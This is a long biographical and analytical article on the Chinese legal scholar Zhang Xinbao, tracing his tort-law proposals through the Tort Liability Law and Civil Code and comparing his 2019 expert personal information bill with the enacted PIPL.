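# Zhang Xinbao: a career in Chinese tort law and personal information law

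## Education, university posts, journal editing and honours

Zhang Xinbao (张新宝, born December 1961) is a Chinese legal scholar and a professor at Renmin University of China Law School in Beijing. He became known for his work on tort law, the branch of private law that deals with compensation for harm, and later became a prominent writer on the protection of personal information. China built most of its law in both fields during his working life. When he finished his first degree in 1984, the People's Republic had no general civil statute. It now has a Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2021, and a Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since 1 November 2021. Zhang proposed a plan for the tort rules in 2003, wrote a complete personal information bill with Ge Xin in 2019, and in 2024 turned to the personal information in the data that companies use to train generative AI. His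 career is a useful case for studying how far a law professor in China can affect the text of a statute.

### Tort, privacy and personal information

A tort is a civil wrong, outside contract, for which the wrongdoer must compensate the person harmed. A surgeon who operates carelessly or a newspaper that prints a damaging falsehood commits a tort. The injured person brings the claim, usually for money. In the summary of his English-language book on Chinese tort law on Springer's website, Zhang presents the subject as a conflict between protecting victims and leaving other people free to act. Making compensation easy to win helps the injured but raises the cost of driving, publishing or running a factory, and much of the argument over tort statutes is about how to balance these effects.

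The Civil Code defines privacy as the peace of a person's private life, together with the spaces, activities and information that the person does not want others to know about. A commentator quoted in China Daily said these spaces include private rooms in banks and restaurants, a person's email inbox, and groups on the messaging service WeChat.

Personal information is a wider category in one respect, because it need not be secret. It means information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and the Code's examples include names, birth dates, identity card numbers, addresses and phone numbers. The name and number on a parcel are personal information even though couriers can read them. A medical record is also personal information, but most people would want to keep it private, so the two categories overlap. Where they overlap, the Code applies its privacy rules first, and its personal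 information rules if the privacy rules don't cover the matter. In *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, Zhang and Ge (2019) proposed a similar rule for sensitive personal information, which is data whose leak or misuse can easily cause harm, such as biometric or medical records. Privacy law would also apply to this information if it was private.

Tort law connects the three ideas. Someone who loses money or suffers distress because a company leaked their data often has no contract to sue on, so they have to show that the leak was a civil wrong. Personal information law was therefore fairly close to what a tort scholar already studied.

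### Training and academic posts

Zhang earned his LL.B. in 1984 at the Southwest College of Political Science and Law in Chongqing and his LL.M. in 1986 at Renmin University's law department. In 1986 he also joined the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body whose scholars also advise the government. That April, the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, had adopted the General Principles of Civil Law, the country's first general statute on private law. Its provisions on liability were brief and left much for the courts and for civil law scholars like Zhang to work out.

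From 1991 to 1993 he studied American tort law at Syracuse University in New York State. Judges developed most of that law case by case, as a collection of separately named wrongs such as battery, defamation and negligence. Civil codes in continental Europe tend to start instead with a broad statement of when a person is liable. China would have to choose between these methods or combine them, and Zhang later took a position on that choice. The dates show only that his studies at Syracuse could have influenced his position.

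Zhang joined CASS in 1986, received his doctorate there in 1997 and left for Renmin in 2002. The information on his three degrees and Syracuse years comes from the author's note to his Springer book, a note he probably wrote himself. The 1986 and 2002 dates have weaker support, although 2002 is unlikely to be far off. In *Tort law model* (2003), a five-page article in Renmin's law journal, *The Jurist* (法学家), he already signed as a professor and doctoral supervisor at the law school and a researcher at the university's centre for civil and commercial law. He gave the same two affiliations more than twenty years later in *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究* ("Research on personal information protection in generative AI training data").

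Zhang's books show roughly the order in which his interests developed. The entry *Zhang, Xinbao* in VIAF, an international file that merges author records from many libraries, lists a 1997 book on the legal protection of reputation, another on the right to privacy, a study of torts on the internet, and a volume on European data protection rules and the guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Tort law protects both reputation and privacy as interests of the person. The internet then made these interests much easier to injure and gave companies a reason to collect information about everyone. The VIAF entry also wrongly includes *Commissioner Lin and the Opium War*, a history published in 1964, when Zhang was two years old. Its author was Hsin-pao Chang, whose name is written Zhang Xinbao in modern romanisation.

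### Editing *China Legal Science*

Zhang has also been editor-in-chief of China Legal Science Journals Press, which produces *China Legal Science* (中国法学). The journal belongs to the China Law Society, the official national association of legal scholars and practitioners, and is one of the most prestigious in which a Chinese law professor can publish. Chinese law schools give heavy weight to publication in a short list of leading journals when they hire and promote. An editor-in-chief makes the final decision on which manuscripts appear, after peer review, and helps decide which subjects get a special issue or a group of articles. When a major bill is before the legislature, the editor helps decide which scholars' criticisms of it reach the widest professional audience.

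Editing a journal is a real form of influence, but it is hard to trace because rejected manuscripts leave no public record. Zhang's time as an editor is also hard to date. The author's note to the Springer book gives his title but not the years he held it. His 2024 byline mentions no journal post, and neither did Legal Daily (2022), a national newspaper on legal affairs, when it named him among the speakers at a conference. He may have stepped down by then, but these omissions are weak evidence of it, because the newspaper was identifying speakers by their role in the association that held the conference, and academics often leave an office out of a byline.

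Without firm dates for Zhang's editorship, readers cannot tell whether he was running the journal when it published a particular article of his. This matters when using those articles to judge his standing, because an editor-in-chief's article may not have faced the same independent selection as an outsider's.

### Honours and present positions

In 2002 the China Law Society named Zhang one of its "Ten Outstanding Young Jurists" (全国十大杰出青年法学家), a national award for lawyers in early or middle career. He turned 41 that December. The society's regulations for the eighth round, *第八届“全国十大杰出青年法学家”评选办法* (2016), give a fair idea of what the prize rewards, though the rules for his round may have differed. Candidates had to be under 45 and to have produced original or leading research. They also needed notable achievements in areas such as policy advice, teaching, legal practice or explaining the law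 to the public, and they had to follow the official political theory in their research. Law schools with full doctoral programmes could nominate candidates, as could provincial law societies, the Supreme People's Court, the Ministry of Public Security and the Legislative Affairs Commission, which drafts laws for the NPC's Standing Committee.

Winners of the award have therefore usually impressed other academics, but they have also convinced a semi-official body that their own service to the state deserves credit. The award is still selective. According to Renmin University of China's *Eleven RUC Professors and Alumni Won ‘National Outstanding Young Jurist’ Title* (2023), the tenth round produced ten winners and twenty further nominees nationwide. Eleven of those thirty were Renmin professors or graduates, so Zhang's school does unusually well in the competition.

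The Ministry of Education has also made him a Yangtze River Scholar distinguished professor, a national title for senior academics that comes with extra funding. The author's note to the Springer book does not give the year. Zhang is a senior figure in a large field, with several colleagues of equal or higher rank. Springer's advertising for the book calls him "the most prominent civil law scholar in China", but the profession's own ranking does not support this. In 2022 the president of the China Law Society's civil law research association was Wang Liming. Legal Daily's list of speakers at the association's annual meeting named Zhang and another deputy director of its academic committee after the president and many vice-presidents.

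That committee post, as of November 2022, and the two Renmin affiliations in his 2024 article are his most recent dated titles.

### How scholars take part in lawmaking

The 2022 meeting shows how close Chinese civil law scholars are to the people who write and apply the law. More than 50,000 people followed it online. Zhang spoke in the same plenary session as a presiding judge of the Supreme People's Court, a senior prosecutor, and Li Enzheng, deputy head of the civil law office in the Legislative Affairs Commission. Wang said that the period of making the Civil Code had given way to one of interpreting it. He wanted the association to act as a think tank and to help draft judicial interpretations, the Supreme People's Court's binding instructions to lower courts on how to apply a statute.

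Scholars can take part in making statutes in several ways, most directly by being commissioned to draft one. China's Legislation Law, which governs how statutes are made, lets the body in charge of a specialised bill ask experts or research institutions to write a draft. Governments also recruit scholars as standing advisers. Zhou Hanhua took part in an attempt to write a personal information law in the early 2000s. In *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History*, an interview by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, he dated the start of the process to 2001, when the leadership set up a high-level group on the spread of information technology under Premier Zhu Rongji, along with an expert advisory committee. The PIPL took effect twenty years later.

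Scholars can also draft a bill without being asked, but such a draft has no official standing and the legislature may ignore it. Zhang and Ge's draft was one product of a research project that Zhang led at Renmin. The National Social Science Fund, a state funding body, paid for the project, but that did not make the draft a government bill. Zhang and Ge offered it "to provide reference for legislation" and gave an email address for criticism.

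Later in the process, the Legislative Affairs Commission calls scholars to consultation meetings to comment on the official text, often article by article. The public rarely sees a full record of who said what. The legislature also publishes most bills for public comment. A professor, like anyone else, can submit an opinion, or can publish it in a journal, though the drafters may not read it there.

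The legislature's own staff control the drafting throughout, as the timeline of the PIPL shows. On 4 March 2019 an NPC spokesman said that the law was in the Standing Committee's legislative plan and that drafting had begun, as China Daily's *个人信息保护法 (gèrén xìnxī bǎohùfǎ)* (2019) reported. DigiChina's English version of the Zhang and Ge bill is dated 17 October 2019. The official first draft was complete by mid-May 2020, according to a Xinhua report cited by the journalist Zhang Yangfei (2020) in *Draft civil code emphasizes personality rights*. The draft became public that October, when Creemers, Shi and Dudley (2020) translated it into English as *Personal Information Protection Law (Draft)*. The Standing Committee adopted the final law on 20 August 2021.

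The expert draft came out while official drafting was under way, early enough for the drafters to use it, but this does not prove that it influenced them. The drafters also had foreign statutes, earlier Chinese laws and other scholars' proposals. Zhang and Ge drew on much of the same material, so a rule that appears in both their bill and the statute may have come from a common source. Better evidence would be an official drafter's acknowledgement, or an unusual provision that the statute shares with one scholar's text and with nothing older.

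## The 2003 proposal for a Chinese tort law and the road to the Civil Code

China's legislature revived its plan for a civil code in 1998 and gave the early work to six professors, a retired judge and two retired officials, none of whom was Zhang. On 11 January 2002 the Legislative Affairs Commission called civil law scholars together in Beijing, told them to start drafting, and divided the code among them, with the tort part going to Wang Liming of Renmin University. Yu Min (2002), a CASS researcher, described the meeting in *中国民法・不法行為法の起草について* ("On drafting China's tort law"), a lecture in the comparative law journal of Waseda University in Tokyo.

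The main Chinese rule available to the drafters was article 106 of the 1986 General Principles. It made people liable for harming another's person or property through fault, and for harm without fault where a statute said so. A few other articles covered particular cases, such as harm caused by defective products or animals. Foreign laws offered several ways to expand these rules, and the choice among them would affect which injured people could sue.

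### French, German and common law models

French tort law rested on one broad rule in article 1382 of the Civil Code of 1804, which required anyone whose fault harmed another to compensate that person. The claimant did not have to name a protected right. The next two articles extended liability to carelessness and to harm done by people or things in one's charge.

The drafters of the German code thought this left too much to judges, so they wrote three narrower rules. Section 823(1) covers life, body, health, freedom, ownership and any "other right". A claimant whose harm falls outside that list can rely on the breach of a statute meant to protect people in their position, under section 823(2), or on deliberate harm that offends good morals, under section 826. English and American law kept to separately named wrongs, which Zhang had studied at Syracuse. By one count there are 72, not including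 negligence, which is itself a broad category built on a duty to take care.

Zhang compared the models in a 2001 article, *侵权行为法的一般条款* ("The general clause of tort law"). He had just spent six months at Osnabrück in Germany with Christian von Bar, who was leading work on tort rules for a proposed European civil code. Zhang firmly favored the French model. He argued that the German list was so narrow that courts had to keep adding to it. They used the words "other right" to create a general right of personality and a right to carry on a business, and they stretched contract law to protect people who had signed no contract, which made it harder for the real parties to know what they had agreed to.

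He also pointed out that most later codes had followed the French model. The Greek drafters of the 1930s borrowed heavily from Germany but left out the list, and the Dutch and Russian codes of the 1990s also had general clauses. This is weaker support than it appears, because judges seem to end up sorting protected from unprotected interests under either kind of code. Zhang concedes in a footnote that the Japanese clause is French in form but that the courts read it in a German way, asking which right the defendant has infringed. The Dutch clause defines a wrong as the infringement of a right or the breach of a written or unwritten duty, which is close to the German tests.

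### Zhang's combination

In the title of his 2003 article in *The Jurist*, Zhang summarized his proposal as "comprehensive general clause + comprehensive enumeration". He had worked out most of the reasoning in 2001, when he described the plan as a French general clause combined with the common law's method of listing torts. *The Legislation Pattern of Tort Law* (Zhang, 2018), a chapter with the same title as the 2003 article, again starts from the contrast between France and Germany.

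In 2001 Zhang defined a general clause as the only basis in the code for a tort claim, so that every claimant must satisfy it and the other tort rules work out its details. The clause he drafted, the central sentence of his proposal, gave anyone who suffers harm to their person or property a right to claim against the wrongdoer to whom the law attributes the harm, or against someone else who must answer for it, such as an employer, a parent or the owner of an animal. He took the approach of framing the clause as a victim's right to claim from von Bar's European draft, which he cites.

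The clause leaves out two things that a German lawyer would look for. It does not require the defendant's conduct to be unlawful, because a factory can pollute within its permit and still injure its neighbours. It also does not state the grounds of liability. Chinese scholars disagreed about whether fault was the only ground, whether presumed fault was a separate one, and whether judges could divide a loss simply because it seemed fair. Zhang put the grounds in a second article, on fault, presumed fault and liability without fault, so that the general clause would not have to change however the disagreement was resolved.

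The enumeration then sets out the particular torts, but a victim whose case is not listed can still sue. Zhang lists a tort if it needs an extra condition, a different defendant or a different rule on who must prove what. He accepted that the general clause and a handful of supporting articles would logically be enough, since France managed with five. But he thought Chinese courts, at that stage of the legal system, would work better with more detailed rules.

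Suppose a crematorium carelessly loses a man's ashes. His daughter is distressed, but she does not fall ill or lose money. Under a bare list of wrongs, with no listed tort covering human remains, she has to try negligence and persuade the court that the crematorium owed her a duty of care. In a German-style system, the crematorium has not interfered with her body, health, freedom or property, so she needs the judge to recognise a new "other right" or to find a statute that protects relatives. Section 826 does not help her because nobody meant to cause harm. Under the French clause, she has to prove fault, distress and the link between them, and the parties argue about whether such distress counts as harm.

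Zhang's clause gives her much the same route as the French one. He chose the words "person" and "property" over "personal rights" and "property rights" so that courts could protect interests that nobody had yet named as rights. Chinese judges had already awarded damages to relatives in cases about the remains and reputation of the dead, and he thought the breadth of article 106 had helped them. The Supreme People's Court confirmed the practice in March 2001. A year later, the CASS draft included a separate article on harm to remains, bones and graves. In Zhang's scheme, courts can therefore decide a new kind of case under the general clause first, and it can move to the list once they have settled it.

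### The Renmin and CASS drafts

Wang Liming's team at Renmin produced a draft of 239 articles. CASS published a 97-article version in April 2002, as part of a civil code project under the civil law scholar Liang Huixing. Zhang said in 2001 that the Legislative Affairs Commission had commissioned that project too, but in January 2002 the commission gave the tort part to Wang. Zhang moved that year to Renmin, where Wang's team was writing the rival draft.

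Zhang was the main author of the CASS tort draft. According to a note to Yu's lecture, he headed the tort part, designed its structure, and drafted the general rules, the sections on injuries to the person and to property, and the final chapter on remedies. These make up 54 of the 97 articles. Liang, Yu and two others wrote the rest, on matters such as professional negligence, traffic accidents and defective products. The team discussed the whole text, Zhang edited the parts into a single draft, and Liang made the final changes. Article 1 repeats almost word for word the general clause Zhang published in 2001.

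Article 84, in the chapter Zhang drafted, required judges to weigh "judicial policy" when choosing a remedy. Zhang defended the article by pointing to English practice, but his colleague Yu wanted it deleted. Yu did not think that success in England was a reason to bring the idea to China, where principles such as good faith and public order already served the same purpose.

The two teams also disagreed about how detailed a code should be. The Renmin draft had separate sections on seventeen kinds of tort, including those committed by the press, on the internet and in securities trading. At a commission meeting, the draft's supporters argued that many judges were poorly trained and that ordinary people should be able to find their own problem in the law. Yu answered that better judges had to come from better selection and training, and that very detailed rules would leave courts stuck when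 a new kind of case came up. The CASS team left out a section on the press because it wanted to protect free speech and thought the ordinary rules on reputation were enough. The Renmin team also wanted tort to have its own book in the code, while CASS kept it within the law of obligations, next to contract.

The legislature's staff wrote their own text, and the commission submitted a draft civil code for its first reading on 23 December 2002 (Li Chengliang 2009, *损害赔偿与民事责任*, "Damages and civil liability"). Zhang's *Jurist* article came out the following year, so he was making his argument when an official draft was already before the legislature.

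### The Tort Liability Law

The legislature later split the code into separate statutes. It adopted the Tort Liability Law in December 2009, effective 1 July 2010. The law's outline, with general rules followed by chapters on particular torts, resembles Zhang Xinbao's formula. Zhang Ting, in *中国の新「不法行為法」と環境責任* ("China's new tort law and environmental liability"), lists the double influence of continental and common law among the law's features. But the Renmin draft also combined general rules with a long list, so the outline alone does not show that Zhang Xinbao influenced the law.

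The general rules differ from what Zhang wanted on an important point. Article 2 imposes liability for infringing "civil rights and interests" and then names eighteen rights, from life and health to copyright and inheritance, before a catch-all for other interests. Zhang had argued against any such list, and he maintains that position in his English book, *Legislation of Tort Liability Law in China* (2017). The enacted text is closer to what Wang Liming (2009) recommended some months before it passed, in *侵权法一般条款的保护范围* ("The scope of protection of the general clause in tort law"). Wang found German law the more useful model. He wanted the clause to list rights and interests, add a catch-all, and avoid using harm to define the law's reach. Article 3 gives the victim a right to claim, as Zhang's clause did, but the grounds for liability are in article 6 (fault and presumed fault) and article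 7 (liability without fault).

Scholars disagreed about which foreign model the legislature had followed. According to Cao Xianfeng (2013) in *我国侵权责任法的侵权构成模式* ("The model of tort liability in China's Tort Liability Law"), most considered the law French because it gives rights and lesser interests the same protection. Cao considered it German because a claimant must show that the defendant infringed a right or interest, but he added that it lacks the rules on protective statutes and good morals that the German system relies on. Zhang Han (2011) compared general clauses in mainland China and Taiwan by how well people could tell in advance whether their conduct was a tort, and found the 2009 clause no better than the Qing dynasty's draft of 1911. This criticism would apply even more strongly to Zhang Xinbao's clause, which has no list of rights to guide people.

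Specific rules are a better test of Zhang's influence than the outline, and several of his were not enacted. Article 91 of the CASS draft would have let courts add punitive damages of up to three times the compensation whenever someone deliberately injured a person or destroyed property of sentimental value. The Renmin draft limited punitive damages to defective products, and the legislature did the same in article 47 of the Tort Liability Law. Article 12 of the CASS draft would have made all members of a group liable for harm done by some of them. The Tort Liability Law omits this idea, which came from the Dutch code.

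Article 13 came closer to later law. If a thief attacked a hotel guest and disappeared, a hotel with a duty to protect the guest would have had to pay what the thief could not, unless it proved that it was not at fault. The Supreme People's Court adopted a similar "supplementary liability" in an interpretation of December 2003, and the legislature then included it in article 37 of the Tort Liability Law and article 1198 of the Civil Code. Zhang Pinghua (2018), in *民法典侵权责任编应处理好的三对关系* ("Three relationships to be dealt with in the tort book of the Civil Code"), counts this form of liability among China's own inventions, which makes a shared foreign source less likely. Zhang Xinbao drafted the chapter containing article 13, so this is probably the best single candidate for a rule that he contributed to the statute. This is uncertain, because the Renmin draft also had a section on failures to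 protect.

Article 23 of the CASS draft put a victim's compensation ahead of fines when a wrongdoer could not pay both, and article 4 of the Tort Liability Law has the same rule. The match is weak evidence that the draft influenced the law, because the legislature had already written the rule into the Product Quality Law in 2000.

### The Civil Code and Zhang Pinghua's objection

In 2018, as the legislature was preparing to turn the Tort Liability Law into a book of the Civil Code, Zhang Pinghua, a professor at Yantai University, proposed deleting articles 2 and 3, which he classed as the law's broad general clause. He wanted to base the tort book on the grounds of liability in articles 6 and 7, which he classed as the narrow general clause.

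He argued that the list in article 2 left out items such as the right to one's body and personal information, and gave the false impression that the law protects every right in the same way. He added that the rest of the Code would set out people's rights anyway. He also thought the broad clause was unnecessary because article 6 already covers all "civil rights and interests" and requires the judge to look for fault, so a court can decide a case under it. He called article 3 harmless.

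Zhang Xinbao's own clause never had a list, so that criticism does not apply to it, but the criticism about duplication does. A judge who applied his clause would still have to turn to the next article to learn whether the defendant was liable for fault or without it, and might reasonably ask what the first article had added. He does not appear to have published a reply, though part of one is in his 2001 article, where he argued that a clause based on the grounds of liability is only as stable as the agreement about them. This was a good reason for caution in 2001, but a much weaker one after the legislature wrote the main grounds into law in 2009. The two men also disagreed about unlawfulness, which Zhang Pinghua wanted to restore as a separate requirement because it lets judges weigh one person's freedom against another's interests.

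The Civil Code partly matches each man's position. Tort is in Book Seven, articles 1164 to 1258. Article 1164 states what the book covers and no longer lists the eighteen rights. Article 1165 covers fault and presumed fault, and article 1166 covers liability without fault, so the book is now based on the narrow clause, much as Zhang Pinghua had proposed. The victim's general right to claim is in article 120, in Book One. Article 1165 also expressly requires harm, which article 6 did not. Zhang Xinbao had based his clause on harm since 2001, but Zhang Pinghua also asked for this change, so it can't be confidently credited to either man. Neither man got what he wanted on unlawfulness. Article 1165 leaves out Zhang Pinghua's extra requirement, but liability under it still depends on whether the defendant infringed a right or interest, a question Zhang Xinbao had wanted to avoid.

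Tort also kept its own book, as the Renmin side had wanted in 2002. Li Yongjun (2021), in *民法典侵权责任编的内在与外在体系* ("The internal and external systems of the Civil Code's tort book"), points out that the Code is unusual in putting tort last and having no general part on obligations to connect tort with contract.

### His books and his part in the consultations

Much of Zhang's standing in these debates came from his books. His general treatise, *Law of Torts in China* (中国侵权行为法), was in its second edition by 1998. He followed it with *Principles of Tort Liability Law* (侵权责任法原理) in 2005 and a study of the elements of liability (侵权责任构成要件研究) in 2007. He also translated the first volume of von Bar's work on European tort law, published in Chinese in 2001. He edited a *Torts Law Review* whose first issue, in 2003, included Wang Liming's essay on whether tort law could be separate from the law of obligations.

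Zhang's best-documented formal role in the codification was at CASS, where he was in charge of the tort part of Liang's project when its draft appeared in 2002. Yu's lecture also includes him among the scholars then taking part in the legislative work. He later wrote article-by-article suggestions on the second official draft of the Tort Liability Law and reprinted them in his English book.

His formal position in the last round, which ended with the Code's adoption in May 2020, is harder to establish. His essay on the Code's General Provisions in the journal *Social Governance* and his 2017 article on the tort book in *China Legal Science* are commentary and do not show that he held a drafting post, although the article made specific proposals to the drafters. According to Zhang Pinghua, one proposal concerned people who do something dangerous together. If three hunters fire and one bullet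 hits a walker, Zhang Xinbao would have released from liability any hunter who proved that the bullet was not his. The legislature instead kept the Tort Liability Law's stricter wording in article 1170 of the Code, under which all three remain liable until the hunter who fired the shot is identified.

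## The 2019 expert draft of a personal information protection law

When Zhang's book on reputation came out in 1997, Chinese civil law still protected privacy mainly through reputation. In 1988, the Supreme People's Court had issued an interpretation telling judges to treat spreading someone's private affairs as damage to that person's reputation. The Tort Liability Law of 2009 named privacy as a civil right, as Ding Xiaodong (2018), Zhang's colleague at Renmin, recounts in *个人信息私法保护的困境与出路* ("Private law protection of personal information: difficulties and ways out"). Li (2020) describes the same path from reputation to a privacy interest and then a privacy right in *Information Privacy Protection in the New Chinese Civil Code*.

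Courts continued to use the older approach. Zhou Hanhua (2020), the CASS scholar who worked on the first attempt at a personal information law, discusses several cases from 2014 and 2015 in *个人信息保护的法律定位* ("The legal position of personal information protection"). The judges decided privacy claims by asking whether the defendant had lowered the claimant's standing in society, which leaking a phone number rarely does. Wayne Wei Wang (2024), in *Contextualizing Personal Information*, calls the privacy right that came through tort law "defensive rather than affirmative". That right let people resist an intrusion but gave them little say over what others did with their data.

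Zhang's study of internet torts followed in 2003, but the civil law rules on personal information came much later. The first draft of the General Provisions of Civil Law, published in June 2016, did not cover the subject. That August, Xu Yuyu, a student from a poor family who was about to start university, died after fraudsters used her personal information to take her tuition money. The legislature added a clause to the second draft that autumn, and it became article 111 in 2017. The clause protects personal information and forbids people to collect, trade or publish it illegally, but it does not use the word "right". Zhang examined it in a 2019 paper in *Peking University Law Journal* (中外法学), which Zhou cites on the first draft's omission of personal information.

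The Civil Code kept article 111 and added detail in articles 1034 to 1039. Anyone handling personal information generally needs consent and must state the purpose. People can inspect and copy their data, have errors corrected, and demand deletion if the handling is unlawful. In *我国《民法典》个人信息保护制度的创新与发展* ("Innovation and development in the Civil Code's personal information rules"), Cheng Xiao (2020) reads these articles as creating a personality interest, one that belongs to a person as a person, like reputation. Article 1036 excuses some handling, such as the use of facts the person has already made public.

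### Strengthening two pillars, balancing three sides

Zhang set out his formula in a 2015 article on the move from privacy to personal information, published in *China Legal Science*, the journal he has edited. "Strengthening two pillars" (两头强化) literally means strengthening both ends. At one end is sensitive personal information, which the law should protect more. At the other is ordinary personal information, such as a name or a shopping record, which businesses and the state should be able to use more freely. The "three sides" are individuals, who want dignity and freedom; businesses, which want profit; and the state, which wants to govern. Zhang thinks most of the danger lies in the small part of the data that is sensitive and much of the economic value in the rest, so strict rules for sensitive data and looser rules for the rest could leave all three sides better off.

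The Zhang and Ge bill would give individuals the right to know about, consent to and refuse the processing of their data, to inspect and correct the data, and to demand its deletion. In return, they would give up some control over ordinary data. Under article 34, a company could use data it had already collected for a new purpose without asking again if the change did not significantly increase the effect on the person and the company offered an easy way to refuse. The law would treat the person as having agreed until they refused. This rule would not apply to sensitive information.

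Businesses gain that flexibility in return for stricter duties on sensitive data, limits on marketing and large fines. The state keeps its power to process data without consent when its statutory duties require it. It can also demand data from companies, but it needs a legal basis and a strict approval procedure, and must normally tell the people concerned. If a department has collected data unlawfully, people can ask it to delete the data or stop using it. The department has 20 working days to respond.

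The formula depends on telling sensitive data from ordinary data, which is hard in practice. Because the category depends partly on possible harm, an ordinary record can become sensitive when a company combines it with others. For example, a year of pharmacy purchases can reveal an illness even though a single purchase may reveal nothing. The enacted law has the same difficulty. Yin (2023), in *Whether Personal Credit Information is Sensitive Personal Information?*, argues that the PIPL's definition is unreasonable and that treating credit information as sensitive benefits neither society nor the protection of personal information.

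A 2012 national technical guideline had already divided personal information into sensitive and ordinary, accepting tacit consent for ordinary information and requiring express consent for sensitive information. In *民法典中个人信息的界定分析* ("Defining personal information in the Civil Code"), Cai Chang and Zhang Yaling (2019) recommended the same classification two months before the bill appeared in English. Zhang Xinbao's contribution was to use this classification as the basis for a bargain between the three sides.

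### How Zhang and Ge organised the bill

The bill came out of a grant-funded project on the main legislative questions of internet security, a wider subject than data protection. It has 106 articles in nine chapters. The first three chapters contain general provisions, principles and basic systems such as risk assessment. Chapter IV covers businesses, Chapter V covers government departments, and the last four chapters cover supervision, remedies, liability and definitions. The bill defines an "information business" as any organisation outside government that processes personal information, or any individual who does so for profit.

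The PIPL instead uses a single word, "handler", for whoever decides why and how to process data, and adds a section of five articles (33 to 37) on state organs. Zhang and Ge's draft had 21 articles on government departments, most of which set out how departments could share personal data with one another or publish it. Unlike the PIPL, the draft sorted this data into three classes: open to all departments, open on conditions, or closed.

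The two texts also differ on processing outside China. Article 2 of the bill covers anyone abroad who processes the data of Chinese citizens, although the English translation mistakenly has "within the borders". Read literally, the article would apply to a Paris dentist treating a Chinese citizen who lives there. Article 3 of the PIPL instead covers foreign handlers that offer goods or services to people in China or analyse their behaviour. This test is close to the one in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

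### Consent and sensitive information

Article 16 of the bill requires consent before processing, given through a clear statement or action. Silence does not normally count. Under article 33, consent is invalid if the business has in practice removed the choice to refuse. Examples are a blanket clause, a contract that demands more data than it needs, and a request buried among other terms with no separate option. But if someone hands over information without valid consent, and doing so was reasonable in the circumstances, the same article treats them as having agreed to its collection.

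The PIPL has similar protections without this exception. Article 14 requires informed, voluntary and explicit consent, and article 16 prohibits a handler from refusing service to someone who withholds consent to unnecessary processing. A handler that relies on consent must also ask again when the purpose of the processing changes. On this point the legislature rejected the bill's looser treatment of ordinary data in article 34, which was one of the clearest applications of Zhang's formula.

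Neither text has the GDPR's "legitimate interests" ground, which lets a company process data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's interests. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 had already required network operators to get consent and had no such ground, so the shared omission may not show that one text influenced the other.

Asking people for consent more often does not always protect them better. Ding cites an estimate from Carnegie Mellon University that an American would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy notices of every website they visit. This somewhat supports Zhang's view that the law should not require new consent for every harmless use, although an opt-out also depends on people noticing it.

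Article 21 of the bill, on sensitive information, mostly states a principle. It promises "special protection" and bans collection where another law forbids it. The PIPL is more specific. Article 28 lists examples, including biometrics, religious belief, medical data, financial accounts and movements, and adds all personal information of children under 14. Articles 29 and 30 require separate consent and an explanation of why the processing is necessary. The PIPL therefore protects sensitive data more than other data, as Zhang advocated, but so did the earlier guideline and the GDPR.

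### Automated decisions, marketing and data exports

If a bank's software scored a loan applicant, article 39 of the bill would require the bank to explain the purpose, scope and content of the processing and get the applicant's consent. An applicant who had not consented could ask for a human to step in or refuse to be bound by the result. The same article restricts the use of sensitive information to build profiles. Article 24 of the PIPL does not require consent to the decision itself. When a decision has a major effect on people, they can demand an explanation and can reject the decision if a machine alone made it. The article also bans unreasonable differences in price.

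Both articles resemble the GDPR. The bill defines automated analysis by reference to a person's work performance, economic situation, health and preferences, which are also the first four items, in the same order, in the GDPR's definition of profiling. The ban on price differences has a more local origin. In his interview with DigiChina, Zhou said the PIPL's rules on automated decisions responded to Chinese controversies over price discrimination and the treatment of delivery workers.

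Articles 47 to 53 of the draft deal with marketing. People could enter their phone numbers in a national register, and companies would have to check it before making a sales call or sending a sales text. Each check would be valid for 30 days. Marketing emails would need prior consent or a request. Zhang and Ge said they had learned from Singapore, which has a similar register. The legislature left the register out of the PIPL, but article 24 of that law gives people a way to refuse personalised marketing, similar to the opt-out in article 53 of the draft.

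Under articles 54 to 61 of the bill, a business would have had to assess the risk itself before sending data abroad. It could skip the assessment if the destination was on an official list of countries with equivalent protection, or if the business was sending the data to its own subsidiary or parent company and accepted responsibility for what happened there.

The PIPL gives the state more control. Article 38 requires most exporters of personal information to pass an official security assessment, obtain a certificate or use a standard contract written by the cyberspace authority. Article 40 requires operators of critical infrastructure and handlers of large amounts of data to store it in China and pass the official assessment before exporting it. The law has no list of approved countries. Zhou told DigiChina that the official draft's export rules differed from the EU's country-by-country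 approach, which the bill had largely followed.

One of the bill's export rules did appear in similar form in the PIPL. Under article 61 of the bill, a Chinese company's foreign branch would have needed approval before giving data collected in China to a foreign court or police force. Article 41 of the PIPL requires approval before anyone gives such authorities personal information stored in China. But China's 2018 law on international criminal judicial assistance already had a similar restriction on handing over evidence.

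### Fines and compensation

Articles 96 and 97 of the bill set fines at between 1 and 5 per cent of a company's turnover in China in the previous year. A company with a turnover of 10 billion yuan would pay at least 100 million yuan if the regulator fined it. Article 66 of the PIPL has no such minimum. For an ordinary violation, it allows a fine of up to 1 million yuan, and only if the handler has refused to correct the violation. For a grave violation, the fine can be up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

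The shared 5 per cent ceiling is notable because the GDPR's highest percentage is 4. The official drafters may have taken the figure from Zhang and Ge, but it is a round number they could have chosen on their own, and they used it only for grave cases.

Article 100 of the bill and article 67 of the PIPL both put violations on a public credit record, in nearly identical Chinese, because both copy article 71 of the Cybersecurity Law. Article 102 of the bill, which would let the police freeze a foreign company's assets, also borrows from that law. The PIPL instead lets the cyberspace authority put foreign offenders on a list that restricts or bans sending them data. When government departments break the rules, both texts rely on a higher authority to correct them and on discipline for the officials responsible.

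The largest difference is in compensation, Zhang's own field. Article 99 of the bill provides only that a business that causes harm bears civil liability "according to the law". Under the ordinary tort rule, the victim would have to prove fault. If a swindler phones a traveller and quotes her exact flight details, she can show that she lost money, but she can't inspect the airline's servers to find out whether its security was careless. Article 69 of the PIPL presumes fault, so the airline must pay if its handling of her information caused her harm, unless it proves that it was not at fault. She still has to show that the leak came from the airline. The court bases damages on her loss or the airline's gain, and sets a figure from the circumstances if neither is clear.

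Zhang had included presumed fault as a ground of liability in his tort proposals, but he and Ge did not use it in their 2019 draft. The most important tort rule in the PIPL, which presumes fault, therefore cannot have come from the text of their draft, though Zhang may have argued for it elsewhere.

### Who wrote the PIPL

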